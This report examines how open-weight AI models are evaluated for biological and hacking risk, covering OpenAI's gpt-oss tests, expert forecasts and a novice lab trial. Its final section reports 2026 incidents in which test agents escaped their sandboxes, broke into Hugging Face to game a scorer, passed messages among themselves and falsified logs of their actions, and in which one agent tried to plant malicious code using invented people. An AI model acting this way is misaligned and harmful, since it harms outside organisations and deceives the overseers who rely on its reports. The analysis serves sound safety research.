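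Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues point out that this measures only the released version, which an attacker may well change. In their own tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After modification, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

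OpenAI's researchers wanted to know how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and whether it would advance what AI could do in biology and hacking. They also wanted to know how much someone could raise its scores after release, and how easily.

OpenAI's test assumes an attacker who is an expert in machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend at least $1 million on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could do that would not need OpenAI's model, so publishing it would make little difference to them. But the assumption that this attacker could not build a comparable model is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2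 million, which may be within the attacker's budget. The main obstacles must therefore be expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts.

The researchers made one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity. For each, they removed the refusals and then used OpenAI's training system to improve the model's skill in that subject. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold there and a little more training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

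OpenAI compared the results with those of three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High in both subjects. For biology, it used a helpful-only version of o3.

### What they found

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against human experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
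| Long questions about creating biological threats | Above | Below | About level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on specialists' unwritten knowledge | Below the experts' most common answers | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | Below | Below | Clearly above |

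SecureBio ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

In cybersecurity the extra training hardly helped. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of the five simulated attacks on a computer network unaided. Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. That many tries might be practical for someone searching publicly available code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would tend to attract attention.

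OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level in either subject. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase biological risk without significantly advancing what AI could do.

### What the comparisons can support

If o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold and gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, gpt-oss was probably below High too. But the comparison is much less useful for judging how much risk the release added. The public could use o3 only through OpenAI, which could watch for misuse and close accounts. Wallace and colleagues used the helpful-only version of o3 as an upper limit on what someone might get from the ordinary o3 by tricking it, so an attacker using the public version would usually have got less.

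METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described o3 as close to the High threshold because it had beaten the expert baseline in three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except the one on mistakes in published procedures. OpenAI had also treated a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. So the claim that gpt-oss was safe to publish relied heavily on gpt-oss being bad at finding mistakes in laboratory work.

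Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what rival open models could do, because they modified gpt-oss but not its rivals. Suppose, with invented scores, that the modified gpt-oss gets 50 and an unmodified rival gets 47. Releasing gpt-oss would seem to add three points. But if the same training would raise the rival to 55, an attacker who already had the rival would gain nothing.

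This flaw makes gpt-oss look worse than it should, so it does not undermine the decision to release the model. But it leaves unexamined the more worrying possibility that a modified Kimi K2 could have outperformed o3. If so, the public already had access to a model closer to the High threshold than anyone had measured, and nobody could withdraw it.

Other limitations may have made the test understate the risk. The researchers had fairly small specialist datasets and gave the model only basic tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of it. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss with the methods of 2025, but people who downloaded it will still have it when better methods exist. A company can retest a closed model and add safeguards as methods improve, but an open-weight model has to be safe enough at release to withstand methods that nobody has invented yet.

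These results are test scores and, like Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, cannot show that a novice would succeed in the laboratory. Most of the tests used harmless questions about difficult stages of laboratory work. Gpt-oss handles only text, so it cannot diagnose a failed culture from a photograph. Wallace and colleagues assumed that only scores determine how much risk a model adds, but they acknowledged that other factors could matter, such as how easy the model is to run or how often it makes things up.

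### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI had an interest in the result, since it wanted to release the model. It asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method, and they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. For example, it added training data on mistakes in laboratory procedures and a new test with procedures not available online.

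One of the reviewer's urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to estimate how far open models could answer requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refused its test questions, because most were harmless, so the estimate would reveal little about real attacks. That is a fair answer, but it exposes a weakness in the tests. An uncensored model is most useful to an attacker for the requests that other models refuse, and the tests contained few of those.

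METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to an unpublished draft, though it says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR counted eight.

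METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not explained what would make a model High. OpenAI first said it decided by weighing all the evidence together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders could therefore examine the scores but could not check OpenAI's conclusion that they were low enough.

The review still improved the test. METR asked OpenAI to double-check the results on published procedures. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance there, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

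### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of an open model as the extra risk from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They propose assessing it in six steps. The analyst first describes the threat and the people behind it, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They concluded that the studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

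In their own examples, they found that open image models had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images, because people could adapt the models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop. But they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first.

Measured against the six steps, OpenAI's study covers in detail what gpt-oss adds to existing models' abilities, but covers defences only briefly. It does not estimate how many attackers would get past a DNA company's checks or how quickly hospitals would notice an outbreak. It therefore measures marginal capability, which is only part of marginal risk.

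Judgements of marginal risk can also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues said that the low rating for software flaws assumed the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch's researchers used the model to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had found and repaired these flaws first, as the 2024 analysis expected, but users were still exposed until the update reached them.

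### How every release can pass while the risk grows

Suppose the best open model scores 50 on some scale of danger, 70 would be intolerable, and each new model may score up to three points more than the best open model available. If every developer uses the full allowance, the sixth release scores 68 and the seventh scores 71, which is over the intolerable level even though every release passed the test.

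When OpenAI began testing gpt-oss, it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss was generally better. During the tests, other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were competitive with it. Releasing gpt-oss then seemed to add less to what was already available, although the model was no less capable than before.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that many small increases in risk could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. This can happen when regulators or companies repeatedly accept "only slightly more" risk. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They mention that European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but a new system must not introduce more risk than the current state of the art. Under that rule, the baseline cannot get worse.

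One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers did not consistently say which they used. In the invented example, a fixed baseline of 50 would make the danger obvious, because the seventh release scores 21 points above it.

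But a fixed baseline can also mislead. If the sixth model is already on thousands of computers, blocking the seventh prevents only three points of extra danger. The moving baseline is therefore right for working out what a single refusal would achieve, but the fixed one is needed to see how much danger a series of approvals adds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the stricter view that open-weight releases should not depend on comparisons with earlier open-weight releases. Its reason is that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model that proves too dangerous, but not an open one.

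Competition makes the choice harder. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), if companies also counted the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it assumed the others would. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes companies that allow themselves to weaken their safeguards after a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework allows this. If the competitor's model is open-weight, that condition could become permanent.

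OpenAI considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss and also required the model to be below High. This requirement works like the limit of 70 in the example, which would have stopped the seventh release. Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider absolute risk too, for this reason. Such a limit holds back the whole field only if every developer has one, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's while the threshold scores are secret.

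### How far behind open models are in 2026

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. How soon they do depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch has also made several estimates.

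| Source and date of estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend because the two organisations use different tests, but both put the delay at well under a year. AISI thinks its figure probably overstates the delay slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models.

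Open models have probably also overtaken o3, the closed model that OpenAI used for comparison. On Epoch AI's general capability index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Two newer open models score higher, Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) at 148.2 and Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) at 151.6. The margins of error overlap, and the index is not a test of biology. Still, a developer repeating OpenAI's comparison today would start from a much higher baseline.

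AISI describes the four-to-seven-month delay as time for defenders to prepare. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so if that delay held, an open model would match Astra's hacking abilities between January and April 2027, and nobody could restrict access to it. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026. The safeguards on the open models it tested did little to hinder it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied when AISI asked again a few times.

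It is unclear whether the developers of these newer models have tested them as OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Governments have done some testing. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI and its American counterpart jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found that it was the best open model at offensive hacking and that its safeguards did not block such work. This testing is valuable, but it differs from a developer trying to produce the most dangerous version of its own model before deciding whether to publish it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

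Under the framework, the amount of scrutiny would depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. Open models that surpass them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those well below would need only simplified checks. This would save effort on models that add little, but the baseline would rise here too. An open model that is a year behind in 2028 could be more capable than any closed model of 2026 and still qualify for the simplified checks.

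## Expert forecasts of risk with and without safeguards

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss measured what a modified model could do, but not how likely anyone was to cause a catastrophe with it. In two surveys, people estimated the probability of a catastrophe and how much safeguards would reduce it. A laboratory trial has since tested one assumption behind such forecasts, that AI can help beginners make a virus.

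### From 1.25% to 0.4%

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The institute asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

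| Condition | Median expert forecast for the year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 330 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with the safeguards in place | 0.4% | 250 years |

In these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the safeguards remove 0.85, or about 89% of the increase. They remove 68% of the total risk, which includes the 0.3% that the experts expected anyway. Even if the epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the 0.85-point reduction would save an average of 850 lives a year.

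The 89% comes from subtracting one group median from another, so it may not reflect what a typical expert thinks the safeguards would achieve. Suppose three forecasters put the risk without the safeguards at 0.4%, 1.25% and 5%. The first two think the safeguards would change nothing, and the third thinks they would cut the risk to 0.1%. The median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the survey, although two of the three forecasters think the safeguards are useless. The real answers were probably less odd than these.

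The 1.25% leaves out only the extra precautions in the survey, not hospitals or police.

### Which safeguards the experts had in mind

The institute's headline finding mentions two safeguards: measures against jailbreaking, and a legal duty for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a policy memo on the same survey, shows that the experts also assumed a rule requiring developers to keep the parameters of the most advanced models private. Without that rule, measures against jailbreaking would do little.

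The 0.4% applies to the whole package, so it does not show how much each part contributes. If, for illustration, the two measures on models count as one safeguard and DNA screening as another, and the two are equally effective and fail independently, each has to stop only about 68% of the added risk, because about 10% (32% of 32%) then gets past both. On these assumptions, if the model safeguards failed completely, screening alone would leave the risk at about 0.6%, twice the baseline but half of 1.25%.

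To buy synthetic DNA, a customer sends a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. A company that screens orders compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is.

When TIME reported on the survey in July 2025, American companies had no legal duty to screen DNA orders. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, Presidents Biden and Trump both issued orders that made federal funding conditional on using suppliers that screen. This condition does not cover buyers who do not need federal money. A buyer could also split an order among several companies so that none of them sees the whole sequence. Transformer recommends a central system to spot split orders, a legal duty to screen, and consistent rules across countries. The Belfer Center at Harvard wants the United States to require companies to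 screen every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and to report customers who fail the checks.

The 0.4% figure is therefore a forecast that assumes laws the United States did not have at the time, not an estimate of the current risk.

### When people answer "what if"

Conditional forecasts can exaggerate the effect of the assumed condition. An expert who assumes that AI helps half of all non-experts make influenza may conclude that AI in general has advanced faster than expected, and raise the forecast for that reason too. An expert who imagines major economies passing screening laws may also picture governments that are better at detecting outbreaks, so some of the drop to 0.4% could come from precautions that were not in the package. People who have just given a high number may also feel they should lower it when the next question mentions safeguards.

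The experts put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The survey ended in February 2025, and by April SecureBio and the institute had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team. TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

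That conclusion assumes that the experts would have moved from 0.3% to 1.5% when they heard the news. Later evidence makes this doubtful. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a follow-up by the same institute, which began after August 2025 with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The two panels were different, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that people overestimate how much a test score will change their minds.

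Forecasters in the follow-up also disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The gap between 0.005% and 1% is wider than the 0.85 percentage points that the safeguards remove. If AI multiplied both estimates by four, roughly as in the first survey, a forecaster who started at 0.005% would reach 0.02% and might see no need for expensive safeguards, while one who started at 1% would reach 4% and would probably want them immediately.

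*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an estimate in a similar range for the risk from a lone terrorist, based on historical cases and expert opinion. If AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of attack planning also found a significant effect, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. All these forecasts are highly uncertain, as the report stresses. The Forecasting Research Institute helped to run a survey for the report, so the two sets of numbers are not fully independent.

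### Twenty-four risks under two futures

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts considered two scenarios and, for each scenario, divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

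| Chance of catastrophic harm within five years | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| Number of risks above 10% | 18 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

"Business as usual" means that organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. In late 2025 that included companies' refusals, filters and capability thresholds, so the 21.5% is closer to a residual risk than to the risk without safeguards. The drop to 12% measures only what additional safeguards would achieve. The survey has no figure for the risk if existing safeguards disappeared, which would presumably be higher.

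In the second scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One may have pictured better filters and another an international treaty, so a government cannot use the 12% to decide which policy to adopt. The epidemic survey described specific safeguards, which may partly explain why they cut the total risk by 68%, compared with 44% here.

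The experts lowered their average severity ratings for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. That range is narrow for problems as different as cyberattacks, unemployment and environmental damage. It may mean that the experts made a general allowance for mitigation without thinking much about what could be done in each case. All 24 reductions are statistically significant, but this shows only that the experts consistently gave lower ratings, not that the measures would work.

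The fall from 18 risks to 5 makes the changes in the estimates look larger than they are. A risk leaves the count if it drops from 10.5% to 9.5% but stays if it drops from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparison and warn that small changes in their definitions could move a risk across it. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or above. The 18 risks also overlap. An AI system that helped to make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one event could cause several of the harms. Combining the risks as if they were independent would therefore be wrong. If each had a 10% chance, that calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

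These percentages are much higher than the epidemic forecasts, where 0.3% a year comes to only about 1.5% over five years. Part of the reason is that the study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The 21.5% estimate covers all of these outcomes, so it should not be reported as the chance of a million deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* values 10,000 deaths at $120 billion. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 8,300 deaths, which makes the financial threshold about 120 times lower than the one for deaths. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may not be equivalent.

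The choice of experts probably raised the estimates too. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Some had volunteered through a public form, and people rated only risks in their own fields, which may be the risks that worry them most. They were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a far worse catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

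### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped people do laboratory work, whereas both surveys collected opinions. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone for four hours a day on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and use them to produce adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease.

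Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

The AI group did better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. They later designed an analysis that combined all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

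The transcripts suggest why a model that does well on virology questions might not help a beginner much. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices would have struggled to notice these errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

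This test also lacked safeguards. The developers' classifiers were off, and the laboratory supplied the equipment and DNA fragments, so participants did not face screening of DNA orders. An attacker would have to get past those obstacles. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues for this reason that analysts should study the whole chain of steps to a harmful release, including access to materials and laboratories, and not just a model's knowledge. The five successes without AI also support this point, because AI safeguards could not have stopped those people, but control over materials might have if they had been trying to make something dangerous.

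The result also limits what the 89% shows, because safeguards can only remove risk that AI has added. In the summer of 2025, AI was far from enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza. Only 5% could complete three simplified tasks with all the materials provided. The reduction of 0.85 points is therefore an estimate of how much risk safeguards would remove if models became much more useful to beginners, not of how much they were removing that summer.

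### How far to change one's mind

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that AI had no effect and that it doubled the odds. The trial would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and would find nothing about 95% of the time if there was nothing to find. After seeing the result, that person should think a doubling about 40% likely instead of 50%. If the alternative was a tripling, its probability should fall from 50% to about 22%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a modest one. (The AI group did slightly worse on the main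 measure, which would lower both figures a little further.)

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the result before seeing it. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although there were only 17 of them.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the trial was small and most of the uncertainty about such an outbreak is unrelated to how well novices handle cells. Other factors include how many people want to cause an outbreak and whether a laboratory accident causes one, which the survey also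 counted.

The forecasters' answers also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the new information created more agreement, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so some of the agreement may come from people moving towards the group.

### What the trial can say about later models

The AI group used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Those models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", or of what people could do with AI that had better tools or could run laboratory equipment. The upper limit of 2.62 applies only to the models, beginners and eight-week period in the study.

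The trial also did not test people with training. Half of the participants studied biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. The same model might help a biologist more, because a biologist could spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question.

The gap between performance on written tests and in laboratory work probably carries over to newer models. A model with higher test scores might finally help users succeed in the laboratory, or they might have the same trouble with the manual and visual parts of the work. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, which would be the best way to find out.

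Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected slow progress, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts deserve some suspicion because people in this field have both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected it to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and they expected it to help novices much more than it did.

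The forecasters also said how different results in a repeat of the trial would change their forecasts. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast of a major outbreak would be 0.7% a year. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% in the first survey. This is a little surprising, since making influenza from start to finish is harder than the three tasks in the trial. Forecasters may have been responding partly to the word "half".

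## Tests run with safeguards switched off in 2026

By the summer of 2026, forecasters considering what AI would do without safeguards had real cases to study as well as imagined ones. During tests in which some of the usual safeguards were off or missing, AI agents had attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed such incidents within about two weeks.

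### Why testers switch safeguards off

OpenAI runs its hacking tests without the classifiers that protect its products, because refusals and filters hide what a model can do. As a trusted partner of the developers, AISI can switch off their classifiers for the same reason. In its July tests, AISI also gave the models internet access, because a human attacker would have it.

This is a good reason to remove anything that stops a model from showing what it can do, but not to remove a monitor that only watches, since that has no effect on the score. Internet access is a harder case. A model may need to download tools to do as well as a real attacker would, but the same access may let it reach other people's computers.

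### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release. Each agent was meant to work alone, in a sandbox with no internet access.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got onto the internet on 8 July through flaws in a shared internal service that supplied their software packages. They found Hugging Face login credentials already exposed online, and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the server workers that handle its datasets and downloaded four private collections of code.

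Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their guardrails got in the way, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The American models had classifiers that the attacking agents did not.

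Several safeguards could have prevented the break-in or limited it, but they were absent for different reasons:

| Safeguard | State during the test |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking | Switched off on purpose |
| Product instructions that encourage models to stay within bounds | Missing, because research tests used simpler instructions |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Missing |
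| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Missing, because OpenAI had concentrated on internal coding work |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed |
| Separation of the agents from one another | Failed |
| Staff response to earlier alerts | Failed to prevent the break-in |

Only the first of these clearly had to be absent for the test to work. Whether the product instructions also had to be absent is arguable, since a real attacker would not use them. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked surrounding systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

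That is a large effect, but it may be less reassuring when agents share what they find. In July, a single agent found the working credentials and later a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others then joined in. If a hundredfold reduction had left seven attackers instead of 700, that agent might still have been among the seven.

A shared service gave the agents a route to the internet, and they also used it to leave each other messages, so isolation and separation failed from a common cause. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each purpose.

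The staff response is harder to excuse because there had been two months of warnings. On 8 May, during training, an agent that could not open files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to break into the shared service. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and messages between agents. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue.

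On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Would monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since installed would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI was judging its own monitor against an incident it had already studied closely.

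Alerting responders also doesn't stop a test by itself. On 27 June, responders received an alert, correctly identified its source and let the test continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing work after a serious alarm therefore matters at least as much as the monitor.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited three outside investigators to its offices for a total of six days. Two worked for METR, including Ajeya Cotra, who had written the 2022 takeover scenario. The third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In the same report, Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal research model was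 the main one involved.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked.

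The agents probably did not need to break into another company. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the answer that the scorer would accept. But they wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had got it, so they broke into the company to get round that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, which METR found in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

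The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so this was not the kind of simple misunderstanding that Pinker had found implausible in a very capable machine.

Cotra suggested in 2022 that training would favour whatever behaviour scored best, including behaviour that people did not intend. Her argument fits quite well with OpenAI's findings that cheating had sometimes earned its models reward and that it became more common during the training runs behind this incident. Other evidence fits less well. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, and nothing in METR's findings points to a plan for lasting power.

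METR described the investigation's limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except in cases it marked. The investigators could not run the main model themselves and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. METR also admits it knew its findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

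METR's scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR can therefore support the account of what the agents did, but the account of which safeguards were off, missing or broken comes only from OpenAI.

### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI's own incident began on 25 July, while AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks. It ran seven models 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

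In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

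| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These percentages are a poor guide to how the models generally behave. One agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

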